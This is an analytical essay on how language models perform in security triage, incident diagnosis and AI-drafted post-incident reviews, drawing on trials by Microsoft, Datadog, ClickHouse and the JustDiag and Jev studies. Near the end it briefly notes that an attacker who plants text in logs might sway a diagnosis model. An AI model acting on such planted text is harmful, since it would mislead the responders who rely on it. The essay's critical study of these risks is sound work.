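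### What analysts ask a chatbot

An analyst can also do the investigation and use a model only for small questions along the way. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The model had no access to the company's systems, so the analysts had to paste in whatever they wanted it to read.

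About 31% of the queries concerned computer commands, typically asking what a command found in the telemetry does. Another 22% asked the model to write or improve text, with requests like "make this better". When an analyst starts with their own text, the facts come from a person who knows the incident, and the model changes only the wording. In Google's experiment, the model wrote first. Starting with the analyst's text may be safer for incident reports, though neither study compared the two approaches.

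Singh and colleagues conclude that the analysts used the model to understand evidence and made the important decisions themselves. The queries support this, since the analysts rarely asked for a verdict. But the model's explanation can still determine what an analyst decides. If the model wrongly describes a malicious command as routine maintenance, an analyst may close the ticket without asking whether there was an attack. The researchers did not grade the model's answers, so they can't say how often this happened.

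Security staff do worry about such mistakes. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Many posters reported saving time, but unreliable answers and the effort of checking them made people reluctant to let the tools act alone. Nobody can verify that the posters held the jobs they claimed, and people with strong opinions are more likely to post.

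### Trials run by the companies that sell the tools

Microsoft has run larger trials of its own product, Security Copilot. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) asked 147 security professionals to investigate simulated attacks and gave half of the professionals Copilot. One task was to summarize an incident, and those with Copilot could paste in its summary.

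Microsoft's experts listed 15 facts that a good summary should contain, and a language model counted how many appeared in each. Summaries by professionals with Copilot averaged 6.95 of these facts, compared with 4.67 for those without it, and the Copilot group finished the task 39% faster. But Microsoft did not have the model check for unsupported claims, so a summary could contain an invented remediation step, like those in Google's study, without losing a point for content. The trial is good evidence that Copilot's drafts reduce omissions, but it doesn't measure the factual errors that Google's analysts complained about most.

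Professionals with Copilot put more facts on the page, but that didn't mean they knew more about the attack. On a separate task with multiple-choice questions about an incident, they scored 3.13 out of 5, while those without Copilot scored 3.15. The Copilot group did 12% better at explaining what an attacker's scripts were for.

Microsoft also tested 149 people without security training. With Copilot, their summaries contained an average of 10.6 of the 15 facts, compared with the professionals' 6.95. The novices may have pasted in more of Copilot's text, while the professionals cut what they thought unnecessary. The higher count doesn't show that the novices were better analysts, because leaving out a fact on purpose lowers the count as much as missing it by accident.

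A later Microsoft study, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), looked at companies using the product in live operations. The researchers found that adopting generative AI was associated with a 30% fall in the average time to resolve a security incident. They acknowledge that they can't establish the cause. Companies that adopt a new tool early may also be hiring staff or improving their procedures.

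Bono's phishing trial gives a better idea of where such savings come from. Between 78% and 87% of the increase in attacks found per minute came from sparing analysts the emails the agent had cleared, and the rest came from showing them its verdicts and explanations. Microsoft (2026) calls randomised studies of the agent "independent", but they report the same 77% improvement in accuracy as Bono's trial, and Bono works for Microsoft.

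Cloud Security Alliance reports a 22–29% gain in accuracy from the Dropzone AI trial, but the detailed results don't obviously agree with that. According to Virtualization Review, analysts with the tool were 97% accurate on the first alert and those without it were 86% accurate, a gain of 11 percentage points. On the second alert, the scores were 85% and 81%, a gain of four points. The higher figures may come from a different way of scoring, but neither source explains the difference.

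In that trial, people with and without the tool were also about equally confident in their answers. Virtualization Review presents this as a sign that the tool didn't cause overreliance, but it is weak evidence because the figures don't separate out the cases in which the tool was wrong.

People's estimates of how much time they save are no more dependable. The novices in Microsoft's trial thought Copilot had saved them an average of 38 minutes, but novices without it took only about five minutes longer, partly because many of them gave up. At the university, the three main users of the Companion said it cut the usual time for a ticket by 40%, by half and by ten minutes. Two of them closed tickets faster than they had estimated for working by hand. The other took a median of 20.6 minutes, after estimating that a routine ticket took eight minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30. Nobody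 had timed any of them before the Companion arrived.

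## Reviews written by a model: Datadog's drafts, ClickHouse's test and Hochstein's objection

A post-incident review is much longer than the two or three sentences Google's analysts had to check, and it has to explain the failure. Companies now sell tools that draft the whole review, and the engineers who would sign it disagree about whether a model should write it.

### Datadog's first drafts, in 2024

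In *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety*, Le, Pieper and McGarvey (2024) describe a Datadog feature that drafts a review from structured data in the company's incident software and discussion in the incident's Slack channels. The structured data includes alerts, severity and fields that responders fill in by hand. Software replaces suspected passwords and other secrets with placeholders before the text reaches the model, and restores the originals afterwards.

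Each section of the review had its own instructions, which took the team more than 100 hours to get right. GPT-4 wrote the harder sections and cheaper models wrote the simple ones. Running the queries at once cut the wait for a draft from over 12 minutes to under one, but it also made the sections repeat each other, particularly "What Happened" and "Root Cause". Datadog added more queries to remove duplicates and check facts.

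Both sources go out of date. Responders usually fill in the field for customer impact correctly, but they may not update it. Chat is more current, but it also preserves ideas that people have since dropped. In one of Datadog's examples, an early message said that an incident affected all regions, and a later one said that only customers connected to US West had lost data. The model sometimes relied on an early message even though a later one had replaced it. Datadog links important statements to the Slack messages behind them, but here the link would lead to a genuine message that was no longer true.

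Datadog asked people who had written earlier reviews to compare their own version with an AI draft for the same incident, judging accuracy, conciseness, organisation, coverage and objectivity. They were well placed to judge because they knew the incidents, although an author who had misunderstood the cause would have approved a draft with the same mistake. The team also measured how many words and phrases the two versions shared, but a high score didn't guarantee a correct account, as Tran and colleagues later found with cloud incidents. Le and colleagues add that nobody could be sure the human review was more accurate.

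Datadog's model accurately reported specific events that the logs confirmed, but people were better at explaining how the systems fitted together and what would prevent a repeat. The model had no data about the infrastructure, so it couldn't have worked out those relationships. Datadog found the feature more effective for incidents of low to medium severity and left the deeper investigation to engineers. It marked AI-written text and labelled the document a draft because it considered the thinking a responder does while writing as important as the finished review.

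### What the product writes now

Datadog's software now writes more of the review. *Templates*, in the company's current documentation, lists six AI-written parts: a summary, a system overview, a timeline, customer impact, follow-up actions and lessons learned. These include the system context and next steps, which people handled better than the software in 2024. The documentation gives no error rates for any of the six parts.

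The user can accept, edit or reject each suggestion before saving it. The incident timeline must contain at least ten messages, a safeguard similar to Google's minimum ticket length. According to Datadog's *Incident Postmortems*, whoever generates the review becomes its owner by default, and its status goes from "Draft" to "In Review" to "Completed". The "Completed" status shows that somebody finished the review but not what they checked. Datadog's *Get an AI-generated incident postmortem* describes a preview feature that returns all six parts to another program on request, so a company could file a review that nobody has read.

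The source material for the drafts has changed too. Maher, Rodman and Sandu, in *Accelerate investigations with AI in Datadog Incident Response*, explain that an AI agent can join an incident as a responder and its investigation becomes part of the record. Other software summarizes the incident's video calls and posts to the timeline about every ten minutes. A model drafting the review may therefore rely on another model's account of what people said.

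### Five models and a broken demonstration shop

ClickHouse, which makes a database that companies use to store telemetry, tested both halves of the job in August 2025. For *Can LLMs replace on call SREs today?*, Palacin and Brown (2025) made four recordings of a demonstration shop's telemetry, each with one of the shop's built-in faults switched on. Three covered about an hour each and the fourth covered 48 hours.

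Four models could query the logs, metrics and traces. The engineers told each model only that users had reported issues, and asked it to identify the problem, its root cause and possible solutions. When a model got stuck, they gave it hints.

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments fail for customers with gold loyalty status | Found alone | Found alone | Minor help | Minor help |
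| The recommendation service's cache keeps growing | Minor help | Minor help | Major help | Not found |
| One product's page fails to load | Minor help | Minor help | Major help | Found alone |
| The payment service's cache fills up | Found alone | Found alone | Minor help | Not found |

The models found the cause without help in five of the 16 attempts. The engineers who gave the hints already knew the cause, which an on-call engineer wouldn't know during a new outage. Palacin and Brown added GPT-5, which came out just before publication. It did about as well as o3 on a combined score for accuracy, speed and cost, and it also missed some causes.

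The wrong answers were detailed and confident. Gemini blamed the growing cache on a "poison" product for which it had no evidence. In the last case, it found a switch for simulating failures in the shopping cart, saw that the switch was off, and recommended turning it on. For the faulty product page, o3 gave the right product code but called the telescope "Sunglasses". When the recommendation service kept restarting, Claude ruled out a lack of memory as the cause, while o3 concluded that the service had run out of memory. The table lists both as having found the underlying fault.

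GPT-4.1's "success" with the recommendation cache is the result most relevant to incident reviews. After seven prompts without a useful answer, the engineers told the model that they had recently upgraded the cache logic and asked it to check for a regression. The slowdown came from a switch they had turned on for the test. When they added that response times had risen, the model reported "strong evidence" that the upgrade was responsible and recommended undoing or adjusting it. It had presented the engineers' remark as a finding. This is only one conversation with an old model, but engineers often make such remarks in incident channels.

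Newer models diagnose much better on Edge Delta's tests. In a July 2026 update to *AI SRE agents*, Brown still rates agents as weak on new kinds of failure. Brown also reports that agents at the website company Wix identify the root cause with 90% accuracy across more than 30,000 alerts a month. If that rate applies to every alert, they get about 3,000 causes wrong each month.

### A report on a cause supplied in advance

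Palacin and Brown then asked the models to write reports, and found the first drafts consistently strong across models and faults. But this time they supplied the cause. In their published example, they told Claude Sonnet 4 that a bad cache in the payment service had stopped customers from checking out, and asked it to collect the data for a report.

The resulting report reads well, but some of its numbers are inconsistent. It gives a start time of 23:04:49 and an end time of 03:51:00, which are 4 hours and 46 minutes apart, but a duration of about 5.75 hours. It also reports about 25,000 checkout attempts an hour, or roughly 119,000 over the incident. The 96,749 failed checkouts would be 81% of those, but the report gives a peak error rate of 40%. The model may have counted several error records for each failed checkout. In the gold-status case, o3 found 13,512 errors in the payment service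 and exactly twice as many in the checkout service, which had passed them on.

A reviewer can catch these mistakes with a calculator, but a wrong cause is harder to spot. Suppose someone at the online shop had asked a model for a report on the payment company's outage. The model could have filled it with real data, such as 1,200 payment errors a minute, the time of the first failure and the number of lost orders. A reviewer who checked the figures would have found them all correct, even though the payment company had no outage.

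In ClickHouse's test, the models wrote well whether or not they could have found the cause themselves. When a person writes a review, a vague or muddled explanation often shows that the writer hasn't understood the failure, but a reviewer can't count on that sign in a model's draft. ClickHouse didn't test whether a model would object to a false cause. Repeating the exercise with the wrong fault in the prompt would test that.

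### Hochstein's objection

Lorin Hochstein, the engineer who thought Cloudflare's suspicion of an attack was reasonable, argued against model-written reviews in June 2026. In Surfing Complexity's *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, Hochstein objects to letting a model write the explanation, but not to using AI for the sometimes tedious work of gathering material.

The argument's premise is that writing shows people what they don't understand. An engineer at the shop may feel sure she knows why payments failed until she has to write the sentence connecting a deleted index to an expired payment session. The evidence for this is experience rather than measurement. Le and colleagues agree, even though they built a drafting tool, and one of Google's analysts valued writing summaries for the same reason. An experiment could test this by having some responders write a review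 and others edit a draft, then questioning both groups about the incident.

Hochstein continues that if a model writes the review, nobody has to ask whether the explanation fits the evidence. The model may invent a connection between two systems or miss one that mattered, and it won't interview the people involved. Google's study and ClickHouse's test both provide good evidence that models make such mistakes. Call transcripts help with the missing interviews, because they would preserve something like the colleague's remark at the shop about rebuilding the index safely. But they can't explain why a responder distrusted a status page if she never mentioned it.

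Hochstein also argues that a wrong review is never tested, whereas faulty code misbehaves when someone runs it and a wrong diagnosis doesn't help end the outage. But agents on SREGym often repaired systems they had misdiagnosed, so a wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed too. A repeat incident does test a review to some extent, though it may take years to happen. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes an automation bug that erased the disks of caching machines around the world. A similar incident three years later did far less damage because engineers had acted on the first review. A repeat doesn't prove that the review was wrong, because the team may have found the right cause and never finished the repairs.

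*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes an attempt to build an earlier test. Researchers planted defects in good reports by security analysts, producing a set of 44, and checked whether a model lowered its scores for the right qualities. They drew on comments from real reviews, such as a complaint that a report never explained why a connection had taken place. A reader can notice that gap from the text alone, but this kind of test could easily miss an explanation that is wrong but well argued, because it leaves no gap.

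Finally, Hochstein doubts that people who use a model to save effort will put much effort into checking it. The evidence is mixed. Analysts at Google and at the university left many drafts almost untouched, but nobody knows how many of those drafts were wrong. The law students caught most of their assistant's mistakes when they had quotations to check against. The wish to save effort may matter less when checking is easy, but the cause of an outage is seldom easy to check.

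### Replies to the objection

The most practical reply is that the alternative is often a poor review or none. Google's chapter includes an example of a bad review, with no background, an empty section on the recovery and a publication date four months after the incident. This teaching example doesn't show how common such reviews are, but Google also warns that quality suffers when teams are overloaded. Datadog's drafts worked better for less serious incidents, which are probably the ones that busy teams skip. An accurate AI timeline is more useful than nothing, but this reply is weaker for a major outage, where a company has good reason to make time for a review.

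Another reply is that the document matters less than the repairs. A post on The Bit Shift, a personal blog, argues that AI should reconstruct the timeline before the review meeting so that engineers can spend the meeting preventing the next outage. That works if the draft has the cause right. At the shop, engineers relying on the draft would spend the meeting discussing backup payment companies, and nothing would stop the next database change from deleting another index.

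People can also edit what the model writes, although Google's study did not establish how many errors remain afterward. Editing may be a weaker test of understanding than writing, because the draft already groups the events. An engineer can correct every name and time in it without asking whether the second event caused the third.

Hochstein would accept a compromise in which the model gathers material and people write the explanation. Datadog's product already allows this, because each AI-written part is a separate item in the template. A team could have the model draft the timeline and customer impact but not the lessons and follow-up actions. The model would still select which events the writer sees, so the writer would need access to the full record.

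### From a guess in the channel to the next diagnosis

A wrong review can do more damage if it becomes evidence in a later incident. At 19:09, the shop's responder might write in the incident channel that she thinks the payment company is at fault. Datadog's *Incident AI* lets responders pass such a hunch to the AI agent as a "hypothesis seed", and the agent posts its conclusion in the same channel. If that conclusion matches hers, the record seems to contain two independent opinions, even though the agent started from her hunch.

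A summary of the next call records that the team is working on the payment problem, and the draft review then names the payment company as the cause. The owner remembers working on payments, finds the draft plausible and marks it completed. The words "I think" have disappeared and the guess is now the official explanation, although nobody lied or ignored a warning.

Six months later, checkouts fail again. Several products are designed to bring the old explanation back at this point:

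- Datadog's users can ask its assistant for the root cause of an earlier incident. Bujnowski, in *Create actionable postmortems automatically with Datadog*, also recommends tagging reviews so that responders can find them by error or affected service.
- Datadog's *Bits Memories*, a preview feature, learns from the reviews and runbooks that a team shares and applies them when they seem relevant.
- Google's AI Insights extracts information from known incidents and makes it available to agents for later investigations, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues.
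- Observe's *AI SRE persistent memories* describes an assistant that finds the earlier root cause and "skips the exploratory phase". It also remembers causes that it has ruled out, so a database wrongly cleared the first time might escape attention again.

Carlesso (2026), in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, calls the reuse of lessons from past incidents a "virtuous cycle". Reuse helps when the lessons are right, but it can also carry a wrong cause from an old review into the next diagnosis. This risk is inferred from how the products work, since no published incident appears to show it happening from beginning to end.

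Experiments on other kinds of AI agents make the inference more plausible. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents retrieve faulty records of earlier tasks, use them in the current task and store the result for later ones. When the researchers added errors to the starting memory of a driving agent, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, even though nothing new entered the memory. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) separates two effects. An error propagates when it changes what an agent does next, and reproduces when the agent writes it into a new lesson. At the shop, an error would propagate if a responder turned to the payment company because of the old review, and reproduce if the new review also named that company as the cause.

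Lessons that were once correct can also mislead, much as stale runbooks do. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks that required information from earlier work. This information was stored in the conversation, in a notes file, as selected entries from those notes or as a reusable script. In all four forms, outdated experience lost much of the benefit of valid experience. Agents that had used a tool more often relied more on what they remembered about it. An agent may therefore be slowest to notice that the system has changed when it handles a company's most frequent type of incident.

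A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far errors might spread. Suppose 10% of diagnoses would be wrong without any memory. Each new diagnosis uses one earlier review, and a wrong review spoils half of the diagnoses that would otherwise have been right. If e is the share of wrong causes in one round of reviews, the share in the next round is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 × e

Under these assumptions, the loop raises the share from 10% to 14.5%, then 16.5%, until it levels off at about 18%. If people correct half of the wrong causes before the reviews are stored, it levels off at about 13%. The calculation leaves out the diagnoses that correct reviews improve, and those improvements could outweigh the harm.

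Datadog's *Knowledge Sources* explains that the software asks at the end of an investigation whether the conclusion was correct. It saves a positive answer or a detailed correction as a memory for later investigations, and engineers can view and delete these memories. But right after an outage, people may know only that the service has recovered. The shop's team could revisit the conclusion after the review meeting, when someone has compared the payment errors with the trace, and delete the memory if the first answer was wrong.

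## Reports that must show evidence and alternatives: JustDiag! and the Jev pipeline

A team can correct a wrong conclusion more easily if the tool records the steps that led to it. Two systems from 2026 produce such a record along with the diagnosis. JustDiag, which researchers at Peking University and two other universities published in June, has AI agents weigh the evidence for several causes. The Jev pipeline, which the SREGym team published in October, builds its report from a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Language models graded both systems' reports, and neither test involved responders.

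### What a JustDiag report contains

Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, describe a coordinating model that sends questions to agents specialising in areas such as storage and networks. Together they fill in five kinds of record:

| Record | What it holds | Invented example from the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | An observation and where it came from | Queries to the stock database take fifteen seconds |
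| Finding | An interpretation of the evidence | Checkout is waiting for the database |
| Hypothesis | A proposed cause | Someone deleted an index |
| Claim | A statement to check in order to test the hypothesis | Queries became slow after 18:40 |
| Assessment | A verdict on the claim, with a confidence from 0 to 1 and a reason | Supports, 0.9 |

The system normally compares two to four hypotheses and gives each a score. An assessment that supports a claim adds its confidence to the score, multiplied by 1.5 if the claim has high priority, 1 if medium and 0.75 if low. An assessment that contradicts the claim subtracts its confidence, weighted the same way, and a verdict of "insufficient" doesn't change the score. If an agent supports a high-priority claim with confidence 0.8 and contradicts a medium-priority one with confidence 0.6, the hypothesis scores 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6.

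After each round, the system decides whether to stop. It marks a case "resolved" if the leading hypothesis has strong support, no important conflicts and no missing evidence that would distinguish it from the alternatives. "Provisionally resolved" allows for minor doubts. "Stalled" means doubts remain and further checks seem unlikely to settle them. Even a stalled report lists the leading cause, the alternatives, the conflicts and what to check next.

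In one test case, a flood of connections overwhelmed a server, whose disk then showed signs of trouble. A version of the system without these records named the disk as the cause and marked the case resolved. JustDiag ranked the connection flood first, partly because the number of connections had risen before the other symptoms. It kept the disk and a memory leak as alternatives and marked the case stalled, because one conflict remained and one check was missing. JustDiag's report would have helped a responder much more than the one that wrongly named the disk.

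### Sixty-six incidents and an AI judge

Bi and colleagues tested JustDiag on 66 real incidents from a large data centre. Each incident came with metrics and an engineer's account of what happened. Gemini 3 Flash made the diagnoses. GPT-5.4 gave each diagnosis an outcome score, by comparing it with the engineer's account, and a process score for the record behind it.

| System | Outcome score | Process score | Average time |
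|---|---|---|---|
| JustDiag | 57.7 | 50.5 | 457 seconds |
| The same system without the justification records | 51.0 | 44.0 | 316 seconds |
| RCAgent | 44.3 | 9.5 | 64 seconds |
| Flow-of-Action | 42.8 | 9.3 | 276 seconds |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison. RCAgent and Flow-of-Action, two earlier diagnosis systems, don't produce the kind of record that raises the process score, so their low process scores are weak evidence of how well they reason.

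The outcome score gives 40% of its weight to correctness, 25% to grounding in evidence, 25% to a coherent causal story and 10% to practical recommendations, so it is not the share of correct diagnoses. If the judge marks each part out of 100, a report that names the wrong cause could still score 60, which is more than JustDiag's average. The judge could also give partial credit for a relevant alternative, so some of JustDiag's gain may come from fuller reports rather than better first answers.

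JustDiag marked 61 cases resolved, one provisionally resolved and three stalled, while the version without the records marked 65 resolved. Bi and colleagues take this as a sign that JustDiag leaves a case open when the evidence is too weak. They would need to show that its diagnoses were more accurate in resolved cases than in stalled ones, but they don't report those scores separately. The average outcome score was 57.7, so a fair number of the 61 resolved diagnoses were probably wrong or incomplete.

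The researchers also tested ten of the cases with parts of the system switched off. Without links from findings to evidence, the process score fell from 53.8 to 35.4. The outcome score fell only from 53.6 to 49.1, so someone who read only the conclusions would hardly have noticed that the evidence was missing.

When the system listed four hypotheses per case instead of two, the process score, which rates the record, rose from 53.1 to 60.0, but the outcome score, which rates the answer, fell from 63.6 to 53.2. The average time rose from seven and a half minutes to 20. Ten cases are too few to show that extra hypotheses do harm. When the system could choose between two and four, it scored 53.6 in one set of runs and 59.8 in another, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

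### A resolved case with a doubtful cause

In one case, JustDiag reached a resolved diagnosis in 200 seconds, but it disagreed with the engineer's account. The engineer attributed the incident to a burst of incoming traffic that exhausted the server, saturated its processor and probably set off extra disk activity. JustDiag's diagnosis was that the disk was saturated with writes. It reported no conflicts and had assessed every claim under the leading hypothesis. Bi and colleagues present the case as a clean example of a resolved diagnosis.

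The disk hypothesis scored 18.73. The alternatives were a memory shortage that forced the server to move data to disk, which scored 0.98, and programs overloading the processor, which scored −1.20. The report showed alternatives, as it was designed to, but none of the three hypotheses was a burst of traffic, so a responder who worked through them all would not have reached the engineer's explanation.

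Three claims made up the winning score: the disk was saturated (6.90 points), the processor spent much of its time waiting for the disk (7.43) and writes were causing the pressure (4.40). All three could be true if the traffic had caused the writes. They are good evidence that the disk was busy but don't show what made it busy.

Repetition also inflated the score. A single assessment can add at most 1.5 points, so the three claims needed at least five, five and three supporting assessments, or 13 in all. Repeatedly confirming that the disk was busy adds little evidence about what started the problem, just as the four symptoms at Cloudflare all came from one crashing proxy.

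A responder could separate the two explanations by checking whether traffic rose before disk writes did. JustDiag had used the order of events successfully in the connection flood case. In this case, its agents looked at 20 of the 53 available metrics, so "no conflicts" means only that they found none among those 20. A claim also counts as covered even if the verdict on it was "insufficient", so full coverage can include claims that the evidence didn't settle.

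The engineer may have been wrong. Bi and colleagues call these accounts "silver" references because many incidents have no fully established cause. But a report that closes the case should at least have listed the engineer's explanation as an alternative.

### Diagnosis by multiple choice

The startup TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026. As Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* (2026) explains, it reads text but doesn't write any. It receives a question with a fixed set of answers and returns the probability that each is correct. Su and colleagues use it for the judgements in a diagnosis and leave everything else to ordinary code:

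1. The code reads a Kubernetes cluster's settings, events, recent logs and resource use, and summarises the signs of failure in each component.
2. Jev picks the component where the fault most likely started.
3. The code collects more detail about that component and numbers each piece of evidence.
4. Jev classifies the component as the origin, a victim of a fault elsewhere or unrelated. It also picks a category of cause and the evidence that best shows how the fault works.
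5. The code turns these answers into a report. If the component is a victim, or the evidence is too weak, it investigates another one.

In one test, a web server kept running out of memory. Its settings allowed 256 mebibytes, but new copies got only 16. The cause was an admission webhook, which lets other software change a program's settings as Kubernetes creates it. The cluster had four other webhook configurations, so searching for the word "webhook" would not have been enough to identify the right one. The code detected the difference between the two limits and found the webhook that applied to this server. Jev then selected the server from 27 components and, from 26 pieces of evidence, the one that contained both the difference and the webhook.

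The diagnosis was right in all five attempts, though Su and colleagues acknowledge that much of this result came from the code. The report stated that the webhook had rewritten the limit, but its evidence showed only that the limit had changed and that the webhook applied to the server. A responder should therefore read the webhook's rules before removing it.

Across 21 faults with five attempts each, 80 of 105 diagnoses (76.2%) passed. GPT-6 Astra graded them, and a report needed 70% of the available score to pass. The median diagnosis took 14.6 seconds, of which Jev used about half a second. Jev's answers cost about 15 cents in total.

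All five attempts passed on 16 of the faults and failed on the other five. The 105 attempts therefore provide little more information than 21 would, and a rough 95% interval for the success rate on similar faults is 55% to 89%. This consistency also means that a responder who doubts a wrong diagnosis may run the tool again, get the same answer and feel falsely reassured.

### When the true cause is not on the list

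A model that must choose from a fixed list can't invent a component that doesn't exist, but it also can't name a cause that nobody thought of. PromptQL's *How Can Jev Help Prioritize Product Feedback?*, a guide to sorting customer comments, points out that Jev can't propose new categories or explain its choices. The evidence in the pipeline's report therefore answers a separate question, and may support the diagnosis well without showing why Jev chose it.

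The probabilities can also mislead when the list omits a possible cause. Suppose that, given all the telemetry from an outage at the shop, the chances are 10% for the payment company, 5% for the payment page, 15% for the database and 70% for a network fault. If the list leaves out the network, the other three must add up to 100%, so even a model that reasons perfectly will report 33%, 17% and 50%. The responder sees the database at 50%, more than three times its real probability. A "none of these" option would account for the missing 70%, provided the model used it properly.

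The pipeline can recover from choosing the wrong component, because Jev can label a component unrelated and the code will then try another. That doesn't help if the right category of cause is missing or if the code never collected the evidence. In the shop's original outage, the deleted index was inside the database, which had logged no error. Kubernetes settings and events would probably have shown a healthy database.

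A language model could write the list for each incident. In an earlier experiment by Su and colleagues, an agent proposed tests, and Jev ranked them and reviewed the evidence before the agent submitted its diagnosis. Having a model write the list makes it more flexible, but the list could still be incomplete. JustDiag also writes its own hypotheses, and it left out the burst of traffic.

Jev has other weaknesses that matter in an outage. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* reports the weaknesses TypeSafe itself lists for Jev 1.13, the version Su and colleagues tested. The model doesn't count reliably, loses accuracy on questions that take several steps, and drifts as irrelevant material accumulates. Summarising each component first should limit the irrelevant material. PromptQL adds that wording in the input can shift the probabilities, so an attacker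 who can get text into the logs might be able to influence the diagnosis.

### Would people reject more wrong advice?

Experiments on other kinds of advice suggest that showing evidence helps when the reader can use it to settle the question. The law students who caught most of their assistant's mistakes could check a claim by reading one quoted sentence, and comparing the web server's two memory limits is about as easy. But the nursing students did little better when notes marked the relevant data beside a misleading prediction. The report on the saturated disk is closer to their situation, because a responder who checked its evidence would find that the disk really was busy and might trust the diagnosis more.

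Confidence figures have had mixed results. Bono's security analysts accepted many of the agent's wrong verdicts even though they knew its error rate. That rate was a single figure for all "not malicious" verdicts, whereas Jev gives a probability for each answer, which a tool could use to decide when to involve a person. Tech Trenches describes a test on 1,105 security cases in which Jev gave a probability of at least 90% for 41.1% of its answers, all of which were correct. People would still have had to handle the other 59%, and nobody has shown that the probabilities are as reliable during outages.

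JustDiag's scores are easier to misread because they only rank hypotheses within a single case. The connection flood diagnosis, which stalled, scored 67.27, while the resolved disk diagnosis scored 18.73. A reader who took a higher score to mean more certainty would wrongly trust the stalled diagnosis more.

There is little evidence on whether ranked alternatives help, beyond the handful of questions in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

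Alternatively, the responder could propose a cause and the tool could look for evidence against it. In the shop example, she would enter "payment company", and the tool would show her the trace that points to the stock database. She would have to form her own view first, as she would if the tool withheld its diagnosis for a minute. JustDiag already has most of the components this needs, since its agents could check claims about a person's hypothesis as easily as claims about a model's.

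Such a critic could also lead a responder to abandon a correct diagnosis, and it is less useful to a newcomer who has no hypothesis. The experiments on nurses, pilots and security analysts don't show whether criticism works better, because they all tested machines that gave their own answer. A trial could give engineers the same diagnosis alone, with a JustDiag record, or as criticism of their own first guess. It would have to include both correct and wrong diagnoses, because a format that made people reject everything would otherwise look successful.

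### What a tired reader could still get wrong

JustDiag uses "resolved" for a diagnosis that needs no further checks, but incident teams normally use the word for a service that is working again. An engineer who sees it on a ticket could reasonably think that the outage is over when only the diagnosis is finished.

The full record is also too long to read during an outage. JustDiag produced an average of 61 items and 68 links between them per case, and 139 items for the connection flood. At five seconds an item, the average record would take five minutes to read and the connection flood record nearly 12. A responder will probably read only the leading cause and perhaps the alternatives, so the check that best distinguishes between them should be next to the headline. For the saturated disk, that check would have been a graph of incoming traffic and disk writes on the same time axis.
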